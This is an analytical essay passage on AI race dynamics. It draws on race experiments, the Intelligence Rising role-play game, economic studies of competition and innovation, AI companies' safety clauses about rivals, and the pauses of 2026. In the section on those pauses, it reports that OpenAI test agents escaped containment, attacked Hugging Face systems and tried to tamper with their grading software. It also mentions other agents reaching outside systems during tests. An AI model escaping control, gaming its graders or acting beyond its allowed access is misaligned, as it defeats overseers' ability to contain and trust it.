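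The payoffs help to explain why maximum risks of 60% and 90% produced such similar play. If each player sticks to one kind of move for nine rounds, the expected length of the race, then at a maximum risk of 60% a player with a safe rival expects 59 points from playing safe and 49 from playing unsafe. With an unsafe rival, the player expects 5 points from playing safe and 27 from playing unsafe. Each player therefore does best by matching the rival, as in the assurance game, and the same is true at 90%. But players could also mix their moves. Against a rival who always plays safe, a single unsafe move wins the whole prize instead of half of it, with a setback risk of about 7% when the maximum is 60% and 10% when it is 90%. A player who suspects a rival of planning this has a reason to do it first.

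After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that people tended to move unsafely after their rival had done so. In one of their models, a rival's unsafe move more than doubles the odds of an unsafe reply, enough to turn an even chance into about 70%. But in a model with a separate baseline level of unsafe play for each pair, the corresponding estimate falls by more than half and narrowly misses statistical significance.

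The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just moved safely, a one-step lead would lower a 50% chance of moving unsafely to about 43%. This effect is barely significant in a model that includes each player's first move, and not significant in a model that leaves it out. The estimates reverse after a player's own unsafe move, when leaders are slightly more likely to move unsafely again. Players also get ahead by moving unsafely, so it is hard to separate the effect of a lead from the habits of the players who gain one.

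A more basic limit is that every participant had a rival. Overall they moved unsafely 58% of the time, which made them 29% faster than players who always chose the safe move. Rivalry could explain all of that extra speed or none of it, depending on how often people would move unsafely when developing alone. Testing this would require some participants to play alone, perhaps for a prize for reaching ten steps before the race ended. An unsafe move also endangered only the player who made it, so the experiment did not include the shared hazard that matters so much in Gan's model.

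### Leaders, followers and ties

Older experiments on patent races also studied how people change their effort as the gap between them changes. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, tested a model by the economists Christopher Harris and John Vickers in which a race has several stages and luck affects who advances. The model predicts that the leader should invest more than the follower, and that as the gap widens the race should come to resemble a monopoly, with only one firm seriously trying. In the experiment, however, leaders invested no more than followers who were still within reach, and people kept competing across wide gaps. Players who were level did invest more as they neared the finish, but so did players in general, which the model doesn't explain.

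Kassab and Xie (2025) got results much closer to theory in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*. Their players chose no, low or high effort in each round, which added 0, 1 or 2 points of knowledge. If both made some effort, each gained an extra point from the other's work. In equilibrium, two level players both choose high effort and advance 3 points a round. Once one is at least two points ahead, the follower gives up and the leader drops to low effort, advancing 1 point a round. A close race should therefore move the frontier three times as fast as a race that one side has nearly won. The volunteers' effort followed the same order, with tied players making the most effort, leaders less and followers the least.

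Luck may explain some of the disagreement. In Kassab and Xie's game, effort always produces progress, so a follower can tell when it has lost. In Zizzo's game, a trailing player could hope for a lucky round. AI development is probably closer to Zizzo's game, since a new method can let a follower overtake the leader. If so, a developer with a lead would have less reason to relax.

These results also fit with the idea that trailing players take more risks. Effort costs money whether or not it succeeds, so a player who expects to lose saves by cutting back. In Fernández Domingos and Han's game, only winners could suffer a setback, so taking risks could hurt a player only if that player won. Their review of earlier contests reports that people often take more risk when they are unlikely to win and when the winner takes most of the prize. A trailing AI company could therefore spend less than the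 leader and still be more careless.

*The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2014) came closer to measuring the effect of competition itself. It compared versions of a two-firm innovation game with no, some and full competition, which was varied by changing how much profit the firms kept when they were level. According to Kassab and Xie's summary of the published results, more competition made level firms invest more and trailing firms invest less. This supports the view that competition speeds up developers as close together as OpenAI and Anthropic. But even the version without competition had two firms, each able to overtake the other, so the experiment doesn't show how fast one developer would go alone.

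Participants in contest experiments usually invest well above the equilibrium level, at which nobody could earn more by changing only their own spending. One explanation is that people enjoy winning and will pay for it. If so, a model based only on profit would underestimate how hard people race, and some of the extra speed would come from a desire to win that people outside business, such as professors or generals, might share.

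### Intelligence Rising

Role-playing games are less controlled than experiments but offer a richer setting. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game about AI development, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Players form four teams: the governments of the United States and China, and one technology company from each country, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. The teams choose policies and divide their research effort, and they may keep either secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. The most advanced technology in the game is AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

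Most sessions had 8 to 12 players. The groups came from university courses, think tanks, student societies, insurers and, in four cases, AI companies. Five larger sessions took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI. In at least ten games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, and at least 39 games included someone with expert knowledge.

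Gruetzemacher and colleagues give no counts of how often players raced or cooperated, only descriptions in words. When all research was public, the companies almost always raced. Gan's model predicts the opposite for open publication, perhaps because in these games publishing kept the teams level while the first to finish was still rewarded. In most games, governments backed their own country's companies against the other country's, and in "a large minority" states competed directly. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, and usually at least one well-resourced team secretly broke it. Similarly, in Silipo's (2005) laboratory patent-race experiment, which Kassab and Xie summarise, players who started level often agreed to cooperate, then stopped as they approached the finish.

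Near the end of almost every session, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait because of safety concerns. No team took it, although many players knew about the dangers and had spent the game telling others about them. Some groups did pause development earlier, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that this often led to a better outcome.

But the designers had built much of the race into the rules. They gave each team its own conditions for victory, and they made AI advance faster in the game than they expected in reality, to show players that progress might be quick. They also designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so when companies outran governments, the players were largely doing what the rules encouraged. The refusal to delay deployment is more informative, because teams could have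 chosen to wait. But it came at the end of a session, when a team that waited might have no later turn in which to benefit.

The record of the games is also thin. The paper rests on the recollections of three of its four authors, who helped design the game and ran the sessions. Facilitators filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and also that facilitators pushed the stories "in particular directions", both explicitly and implicitly.

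### From players to boards and governments

An online volunteer who risks £2 against an anonymous stranger will never meet that rival again, has no reputation to protect and finishes in about 20 minutes. Chief executives know one another, deal with the same rivals for years and can lose their jobs or their companies. Some of these differences should make executives more careful than the volunteers, and others should make them more competitive. The size of a measured effect, such as the doubled odds of an unsafe reply, therefore can't be carried over to AI companies. The direction of an effect is more likely to carry over, particularly when it is the same in experiments with different rules.

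Boards and governments decide as groups. *Leadership and Communication in a Group Contest* reports an experiment in which teams with leaders tended to invest more in the contest than teams without them, except when the leaders of rival teams could talk to each other. Most race experiments use individuals who can't communicate, so they leave out leadership, which may intensify a race, and communication between rivals, which may calm it.

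Expert players know far more about AI than the average volunteer, but in a role-play they act as they think a company or government would. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players portrayed China's government as consistent and relatively careful about safety. Nearly all of the in-person games took place in Europe or the United States, so that portrayal mostly reflects how Westerners imagine Chinese leaders. Even American players had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing one from the other.

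The same caution applies to players who raced while playing a technology company. Their racing may show how being in that position changes people's behavior, or only that they expect technology companies to race. But if executives expect each other to race, that expectation alone can speed up development, as in the assurance game.

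## What competition did to innovation in other industries

Economists have studied whether companies in older industries innovate more when they face more competition, using patent counts, the timing of product launches and the speed of computer chips. The answer varies by industry, and the reasons it varies are more useful for judging AI than any single result.

### Schumpeter, Arrow and the replacement effect

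The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that large firms with market power innovate more than firms in crowded markets. A new product is expensive to develop, and a firm will pay for it only if it expects high profits afterwards. If it expects competitors to drive the price down quickly, it has no reason to invest. A large, established firm may also have research skills and equipment that a newcomer lacks.

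Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that, on the contrary, a monopolist has less incentive to innovate than a competitive firm. Suppose a monopolist earns $60 million a year from its product, and a new version would earn $100 million but make the old one worthless. The monopolist would gain only $40 million a year from the new version. In a competitive market, price-cutting has left sellers earning almost nothing from the old product, so a seller that develops the new version gains nearly the full $100 million. If development costs the equivalent of $70 million a year, a competitive seller will pay for it and the monopolist won't. Economists call this the replacement effect.

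Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in 1982 that an established seller may innovate to keep a rival out. Suppose a newcomer could also develop the new version, and the old product would still attract some buyers. If the newcomer develops it first, price competition leaves the newcomer with $50 million a year and the established seller with $20 million. If the established seller develops it first, it remains the only seller and earns $100 million. Being first is therefore worth $80 million a year to the established seller and only $50 million to the newcomer, so the established seller should be willing to outspend the newcomer. The same is true whenever one seller alone earns more than two competing sellers earn together, here $100 million against $70 million. A company with no current rivals might therefore still hurry because it fears future ones.

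The argument is weaker when success depends on luck, as in a patent race, because the established firm may spend heavily only to replace its own product sooner. The two firms may also make a deal instead of competing. In the model in *Incumbency and R&D Incentives* (Gans and Stern, 2000), a newcomer that succeeds licenses its invention to the established firm, because a monopoly leaves more profit to share. If patents are weak, the established firm still does its own research, partly to negotiate a lower price for the license.

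All of these arguments assume that firms want to maximize profit. Some economists have instead considered managers who mainly want to keep their jobs. If such managers avoid the effort of innovating until competition threatens to bankrupt the firm, more competition leads to more innovation.

In 1989, after decades of research, the economists Wesley Cohen and Richard Levin called the evidence on Schumpeter's claim "inconclusive" (quoted in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, Goettler and Gordon, 2011). One difficulty is that innovation also changes competition, since a successful inventor can drive its rivals out of business. If an industry has one dominant firm and many patents, the firm's dominance may have led to the patents or resulted from them.

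### The inverted U

Schumpeter and Arrow may each have been right about different amounts of competition. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, found that innovation in British industry rose with competition up to a point and then fell, forming an upside-down U when graphed.

The study covered 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. It measured innovation by counting the firms' American patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. It measured competition in each industry as 1 minus average profit as a share of sales, after the cost of capital. An industry with profits of 10% scores 0.9, and one with no profits scores 1. The fitted curve shows innovation peaking where profits are about 5% of sales, close to the middle of the sample. It implies that, compared with this peak, the same industry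 would produce about a third less innovation with profits of 10%, and over 40% less with no profits.

Because innovation also affects competition, Aghion and colleagues also used changes in competition that came from government policy, such as Margaret Thatcher's privatisations, the European single market and the rulings of Britain's competition authority. The curve hardly changed. When they measured innovation by research spending, the curve had the same shape but was not statistically significant. They had much less data on spending, because British firms did not have to report it before 1990.

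The explanation starts with two firms that are either level or one step apart. In a simple version, the firm in front earns 100 and the firm behind earns nothing. Level firms earn 50 each if competition is gentle and they avoid undercutting each other, and nothing if competition is fierce. A level firm therefore gains 50 by moving ahead under gentle competition and 100 under fierce competition, so fierce competition gives it more reason to innovate. A firm that is behind makes less effort under fierce competition, because catching up would earn it nothing instead of 50. It may still try to catch up in the hope of later moving ahead.

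How competition affects innovation in an industry depends on how often its firms are level. When competition is weak, laggards catch up quickly and level firms are slow to separate, so most industries are level and more competition speeds up innovation. When competition is strong, level firms soon separate and laggards seldom catch up, so most industries have a leader and a discouraged follower, and more competition slows innovation. In the British data, firms differed more in productivity where competition was stronger, which fits this account. The laboratory game that Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues ran with volunteers produced the same two responses.

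In the 2005 model, the effect of competition on innovation depends on how easily a laggard can catch up by copying, without doing any research. The equations imply that more competition always slows innovation if copying is impossible, and always speeds it up if copying is easy enough to keep firms level. The inverted U appears only between these extremes.

Later work has not always reproduced the inverted U. In Aghion and colleagues' model, the leader never innovates, because its rival would automatically copy its previous technology and remain just one step behind. Goettler and Gordon built a comparable model in which leaders can keep innovating. Fiercer competition still made level firms innovate faster and laggards innovate more slowly, but it also made leaders innovate faster, and the inverted U disappeared. Igami and Uetake (2016) studied hard disk makers, whose number fell from about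 a dozen to three in 20 years. They found that innovation levelled off at higher levels of competition instead of falling. The two responses behind the inverted U therefore have better support than the curve itself.

### Intel without AMD

Studies that compare industries also mix markets that differ in many other ways. Goettler and Gordon avoided this by studying only the market for personal computer processors, where Intel and AMD sold about 95% of the units between 1993 and 2004. Speed tests measure innovation in processors more directly than patents do, and performance on them doubled about every seven quarters.

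Nobody could observe the market without AMD, so Goettler and Gordon built a model of it. Each quarter, the two companies choose their prices and research spending, while buyers decide whether to upgrade now or wait for something better. Research doesn't always succeed, but each success raises performance by roughly a fifth. A company that is behind can improve more easily because it can learn from the leader. Goettler and Gordon adjusted the model until its average prices, market shares and rates of improvement resembled the real ones, then ran it again with different competitors.

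| Who makes the processors | Improvements to the best processor per quarter | Compared with Intel and AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD | 0.599 | |
| Intel alone | 0.624 | 4% faster |
| Intel and an identical copy of Intel | 0.501 | 16% slower |
| A planner who counts all the benefits to buyers | 0.869 | 45% faster |

In one model of the processor industry, processors would have improved 4.2% faster without AMD, so ten years of progress would have taken about nine years and seven months. For this small gain, Intel would have spent $1.67 billion a quarter on research, twice what the two companies spent together. Buyers would still have been $12 billion a year worse off, because prices would have been 50% higher.

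A monopolist innovates quickly in this model because processors last for years. In 2004, 82% of computer purchases were replacements. Most of Intel's potential customers already had a working processor, so Intel had to offer a much better one to sell to them again. As a monopolist, it could also charge more for the improvement. Price competition reduces that reward, especially when the two companies' processors are equally good. Goettler and Gordon also ran the model with companies that set prices without considering how current sales reduce future demand, and in that version competition made innovation faster.

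Two companies also innovate faster than one if enough people are buying their first computer, or if buyers care a great deal about quality and little about price. But Goettler and Gordon estimate that real buyers cared far less about quality than that, so a modest error in measuring their tastes wouldn't change the answer.

AMD accused Intel of shutting it out of the market by rewarding computer makers that bought only from Intel, and Intel paid $1.25 billion in 2009 to settle the claims. In the model, innovation is fastest when AMD can't sell to half the market, at 4.8% above the estimated rate. That is only slightly faster than under a full monopoly, but it again suggests that the pace of innovation doesn't simply rise or fall with the amount of competition.

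How easily companies can copy each other matters more. In a simulation of 75 years, two equal companies innovate about 20% more slowly than a monopolist when they can learn from each other as easily as Intel and AMD did. If learning from the leader is only 40% as easy, they innovate 11% faster than a monopolist. If it is impossible, they compete intensely at first but innovate about 30% more slowly than a monopolist on average. Being the leader instead of the laggard is then worth over $300 billion, compared with $75 billion when copying is as easy as it was for Intel and AMD. Once a company falls seven steps behind, it stops trying, and the leader relaxes. This quiet period affects the 75-year average much more than the initial contest does.

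The 4.2% result makes it hard to argue that processors improved so quickly mainly because Intel had to compete with AMD. But the model relies on too many assumptions for the result to be convincing evidence that AMD slowed Intel's innovation.

### Why established disk makers were late

Hard disks offer a test of the replacement effect. Over several decades the disks shrank from 14 inches across to 2.5, and each new size brought new companies into the industry. Only about half of the established makers ever sold the next size, and those that did were about two years behind the newcomers. A company that already sells 5.25-inch drives has less to gain from selling 3.5-inch ones than a newcomer does, which could help explain such delays, along with the bureaucracy and old habits that people often blame.

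In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2017) estimated that the replacement effect accounted for at least 57% of the gap in innovation between established companies and newcomers.

The working version, *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2013), explains in detail how Igami studied the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998. He used prices and sales to estimate how much the new drives drew customers from the old ones. He then estimated the companies' costs by finding the values at which their recorded decisions to enter, leave or adopt the new drive would have been the most profitable. To remove the replacement effect, he split each established company in the model into two, one that sold only old drives and one that could launch new drives without counting lost sales of old ones.

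Bureaucracy did not put established companies at an overall disadvantage. Igami estimated that launching the new drive cost them less than half what it cost a newcomer, though most of the newcomer's cost may have been the cost of entering the industry. Igami also found support for Gilbert and Newbery's argument. If established companies had ignored the chance to get in ahead of rivals, the gap between them and the newcomers would have been 59% wider.

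But the same rivalry later discouraged established companies from adopting the new drive. In the working version's estimates, their chance of adopting it in a given year rose to 37% as 1988 approached, then fell to 1%. By then about a dozen companies were making the new drives, and it was no longer profitable for another to join them.

Igami also simulated a ban on foreign drives, which slowed innovation and hurt buyers. Broad patents sometimes left society better off, but only because fewer companies paid to develop the same thing. Together, these results support the view that newcomers speed up an industry, but innovation in this study means bringing a product to market. The whole industry already knew that drives would shrink, and Igami took that knowledge as given. Newcomers got smaller drives to customers sooner, but the study doesn't show that they advanced what was technically possible.

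### Opening Bell's patents

In 1956, the Bell System settled a government case that accused it of shutting other companies out of the market for telephone equipment. Bell held the American telephone monopoly, and its research arm, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor. Under the settlement, Bell had to license all its existing patents free of charge, including those that had nothing to do with telephones.

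*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compares later inventions that built on Bell's patents with those that built on closely matched patents from other companies. The settlement led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. An earlier version of the study (2017) put the increase at 17% and found that it came mainly from young and small companies.

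Telecommunications was probably an exception because Bell remained a monopoly there and made its own equipment. A company that used Bell's patents to build a better telephone exchange would have had hardly anyone to sell it to. Access to ideas helped when the market was also open to newcomers.

The study measures what other companies did with Bell's inventions, so it doesn't show whether Bell itself invented faster or slower. It also can't show whether companies would invent less if they expected to be forced to license their inventions free of charge, because that requirement applied only to patents Bell already had. The transistor still supports Schumpeter's side, since a monopoly produced one of the century's most important inventions.

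The transistor also shows that firms need more than permission to copy a technology. Bell's parent company, AT&T, began to license its transistor patents in 1952 and held symposia to teach outsiders how the technology worked. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger found in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* that use of the transistor spread dramatically afterwards, and that both the licences and the teaching played important roles.

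### How far AI resembles these industries

Intel would have innovated faster without AMD largely because processors are durable, and AI models mostly aren't. Customers usually rent access to a model that runs on the developer's computers, so they don't own last year's version and the developer can withdraw it. A sole AI developer would therefore have less need than Intel to improve its product to keep selling it. Models that anyone can download are a partial exception, because they stay available and a paid model has to be better than the free ones. But many people and companies are also still buying AI for the first time, and in Goettler and Gordon's model rapid growth of that kind favours competition. Intel's example therefore probably overstates how fast an AI monopoly would innovate.

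The replacement effect is likely to be weak for OpenAI and Anthropic while they compete with each other, since an old model would soon lose its customers anyway. It would be stronger for a company with no rivals, or for one whose AI products take customers from its older business. The second case could apply to Google if people use chatbots instead of its search engine. Like an established disk maker, Google would then have a reason to wait and a reason to enter before others do.

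The two leading AI developers are also very close. In early August 2026, Anthropic's best score on the Epoch index was 0.8 points above OpenAI's. The gap is smaller than the error in either score and equals about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. If Aghion and colleagues are right about closely matched firms, competition should push both hard to innovate. Google DeepMind was almost eight points behind, or about seven months. A company that far behind might give up, as many disk makers did, or hope to overtake the leader with a new method.

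Copying helps followers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot stay within months of the leaders. Published papers describe new methods, and a developer can train a model on the answers of a rival's model. Researchers who change employers bring practical knowledge that isn't in the papers. AT&T's symposia spread similar knowledge about the transistor.

The effect of easy copying on the speed of innovation is less clear. In Aghion and colleagues' model, more competition speeds up innovation when copying is easy. In Goettler and Gordon's model, two equal rivals that copy each other easily innovate more slowly than a monopolist, but moderate copying makes them faster. Aghion and colleagues vary how fiercely two firms compete, while Goettler and Gordon add or remove a firm. Applying either result to AI would require knowing how much copying lowers a follower's cost of catching up, which can't be inferred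 from the length of the delay alone.

Leads in AI might also start to last longer if developers use their internal models to speed up their own research, since rivals may no longer be able to catch up by copying published methods. AI would then look more like Goettler and Gordon's industry without copying, in which companies compete hard while they are level and innovation slows after one has won. The slow period dominates their 75-year averages, but the early contest may matter far more for a technology that could change the world within a decade. If such a contest is already under way, the current pace of AI development is a poor guide to the pace after it ends.

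The British results are even harder to apply to AI, because Aghion and colleagues measure competition by current profits. An AI developer that spends more than it earns would score above 1 on their scale, where 1 means perfect competition. Such a company can keep spending because its investors expect profits later. Its losses could come from fierce competition or from spending to dominate the market later, and the two would have different effects on how fast it develops AI.

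The effects in these industries are also much smaller than the ones in Gan's model of AI. Across the degrees of copying that Goettler and Gordon tried, two equal companies were at most 30% slower or 11% faster than one. Gan's laboratories finish almost four times as fast when they race as when they follow a common rule. Much of the difference comes from the danger in Gan's model, whereas Intel had no reason to fear that a faster processor would ruin the company. The history of processors and disk drives can help show whether a company would slow down without rivals to beat, but it has little bearing on how much a company afraid of its own product would slow down if its rivals did the same.

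## How AI companies have behaved towards their rivals

The leading AI companies have stayed close together since early 2024. On Epoch AI's index, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. The best score rose by 36 points over that time, or about two points per change of leader. That is less than the error in a single score, so some of the changes may not be real.

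Frequent changes of leader also don't show that the companies react to one another. Suppose two companies improve at the same steady rate and each releases a model every 14 weeks, one always seven weeks after the other. The lead will change every seven weeks even if neither pays attention to its rival.

Releases have become more frequent. OpenAI took 29 months to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5 but only 13 from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, which it launched in September 2026. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

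A company can release models more often without improving them any faster. If it gains 14 points a year, it can release one model that is 14 points better or seven that each add two points, and its customers end the year with an equally good model. Competition gives it a reason to choose the smaller steps, because a company that saves up a year's progress spends most of that year behind rivals that don't. Epoch AI's data fit this account, because the best score has kept rising by about 14 points a year while the gaps between releases have shrunk.

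### Google after ChatGPT

The best-documented early case of one AI company responding to another is Google's reaction to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Google already had the technology. In 2017 its researchers had published the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, and in 2021 it had announced its own chatbot, LaMDA. But it had kept LaMDA mostly private. Executives worried that wrong answers would damage the company's reputation, and a chatbot might also draw people away from the search engine that earned most of its revenue.

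Three weeks after ChatGPT appeared, *The New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google announced a chatbot called Bard on 6 February 2023. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google opened Bard to the public in March anyway. In April it merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, to speed up its work.

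Google held back, as the replacement effect would predict, until a newcomer threatened to take its customers. The clearest change was the faster release of a kind of product Google already had. The merger affected development more directly, but the results took longer, and Google's first Gemini models did not come out until December 2023. ChatGPT also showed that huge numbers of people wanted a chatbot, and that alone might have led Google to invest heavily, even if OpenAI had closed down the next day.

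### Written rules about rivals

Some companies have put in writing how they would respond to rivals. OpenAI's charter makes the unusual promise that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it (quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*).

In April 2025, OpenAI added a very different clause to its Preparedness Framework, the rules by which it decides what safeguards a dangerous model needs. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires of itself. It would first have to confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change, keep its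 safeguards stricter than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

Other companies have similar provisions. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined the safety frameworks that thirteen organisations had published by October 2025. At least six of the frameworks allowed for comparisons with competitors' models, openly or by implication.

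| Company | How other developers' models can affect its decisions |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It may lower its safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | It may lower its safeguards in a similar case, but must keep them stricter than the other developer's |
| Google DeepMind | It may protect a model less if public models with weaker security are about as capable |
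| Meta | It treats a risk as critical only if the threat would not arise without its own model |
| Microsoft | It considers how much a model adds to what people can already do with available tools, including downloadable models |
| Amazon | It considers how much a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

Anthropic broadened its provision for loosening its restrictions in October 2024. Under the 2023 version, the company would have loosened them only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments.

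The case for these clauses is that if terrorists can already get help from one company's model, a second company achieves little by refusing to help them. Williams and colleagues doubt that a company could apply this reasoning reliably. It would have to judge a rival's model from the outside, when Anthropic could not determine whether its own Claude Opus 4 had definitely passed a danger threshold. The company would also need to know about safeguards that the rival may keep secret. Some risks would grow even if a rival's model already posed them. Bad medical advice does more harm when more people receive it, and if each of two models has a 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2%.

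Williams and colleagues also fear that the least careful developer would set the standard for everyone. OpenAI's condition offers some protection against this, because two companies could not keep undercutting each other's standards if every company had to stay stricter than the rival it was responding to. Anthropic's 2025 clause had no such condition, although it required the company to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

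These clauses govern safeguards, so they affect speed only indirectly, by letting a company skip work that would delay a model. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge more closely tied to speed, which was to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Under its new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The leading companies were only weeks apart, so it would seldom have such a lead. A company that didn't want to stop could blame its rivals anyway, but Anthropic's policy openly made its willingness to pause depend on how far ahead of them it was.

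### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the environment meant to contain them. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, hundreds of them attacked systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and they tried to tamper with the software grading them. OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their work over the next few months. The August entries below come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and the later ones come from the companies' statements in November.

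| 2026 | Developer | What it paused | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | No end date given |
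| November | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks |

By 19 August, Siegler was describing the frontier as "sort of paused" in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026), although the companies had no formal agreement.

If developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, each should keep going at full speed when another stops. In August, Anthropic cut back as well, but it may not have been following OpenAI. Its own models had also attacked outside systems during tests, with less serious results, so it had its own reasons to be careful.

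OpenAI's rivals carried on when it paused in September. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) links the pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 that month, and Google began its run of Gemini 4 releases in October. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, called the feedback on the last of these, Gemini 4 Neon, "remarkably positive". These releases don't show that either company sped up to take advantage of the pause. A model released in October is the product of earlier work, and METR attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to its use of AI.

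OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that it had paused "at a real competitive cost" and without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards, but it gave no figure for the cost. By late November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, considered the latest frontier model, though he found it less useful than before in many ways. OpenAI seems to have made up most of any ground it lost in September within about two months.

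### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that Anthropic wanted better protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and better alignment, meaning that the model behaves as people intend. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and promised to extend it if the company was not satisfied by January.

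At the recent rate, six weeks of progress adds about 1.6 points on Epoch's index. That is too little to measure reliably, but it is twice Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in August.

The delay affected only part of Anthropic's work. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and would make up some of the lost time. Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. These employees are a few per cent of its 5,300 staff, but probably a larger share of its researchers.

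Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders can't verify the delay, because only Anthropic knew when it had originally planned to start. The post still accepts that the company changed its schedule in some way. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the October prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The prospectus also warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

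Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy them that day. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) suggests why a delay might please shareholders. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, but only 27% of that went on use that brought in revenue. The other $6.5 billion went on training, research and free users, among other things, so slowing down might make the company more profitable, at least for a while. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, also doubts that spending billions on a race for the most capable model is the best sales pitch.

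If slowing down would save developers so much money, current profit can't explain why they keep spending it. They must either expect far larger profits later or fear falling behind, and the accounts don't show which.

Anthropic was also preparing to go faster. Eleven days before the announcement, it had begun trading on the stock market after raising $81 billion. The Week's *Anthropic* quotes the journalist Jasmine Sun, who expects the company to buy more compute "to reach recursive self-improvement before its rivals do". In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build their own more capable successors. The pauses of 2026 are evidence against the claim that no laboratory can ever slow down alone, since two did so for weeks at a time. It is much more doubtful that a developer could stay slow for a year while its rivals carried on, and nobody has tried.

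### Calls for a joint slowdown

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' petition for an international framework, seems to have had some support from management. Axios reports that OpenAI helped shape its wording, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told reporters that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down. Altman also raised the idea of a voluntary pause by OpenAI and its rivals at a staff meeting in September, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

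The most detailed plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators such as METR the same kind of access employees have, much as some banks have government supervisors working inside them. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators, but the other steps depended on other companies and governments.

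Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk now that today's models are available to study. If developers coordinated, they could take that time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all backed some form of slowdown. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman expected a slowdown to have drawbacks but thought it worthwhile. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. ETV Bharat reported in September that he had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Meta had less to gain from preserving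 the existing order, since its best model was about eight points behind Anthropic's in August, but Musk supported the plan even though xAI was slightly further behind than Meta.

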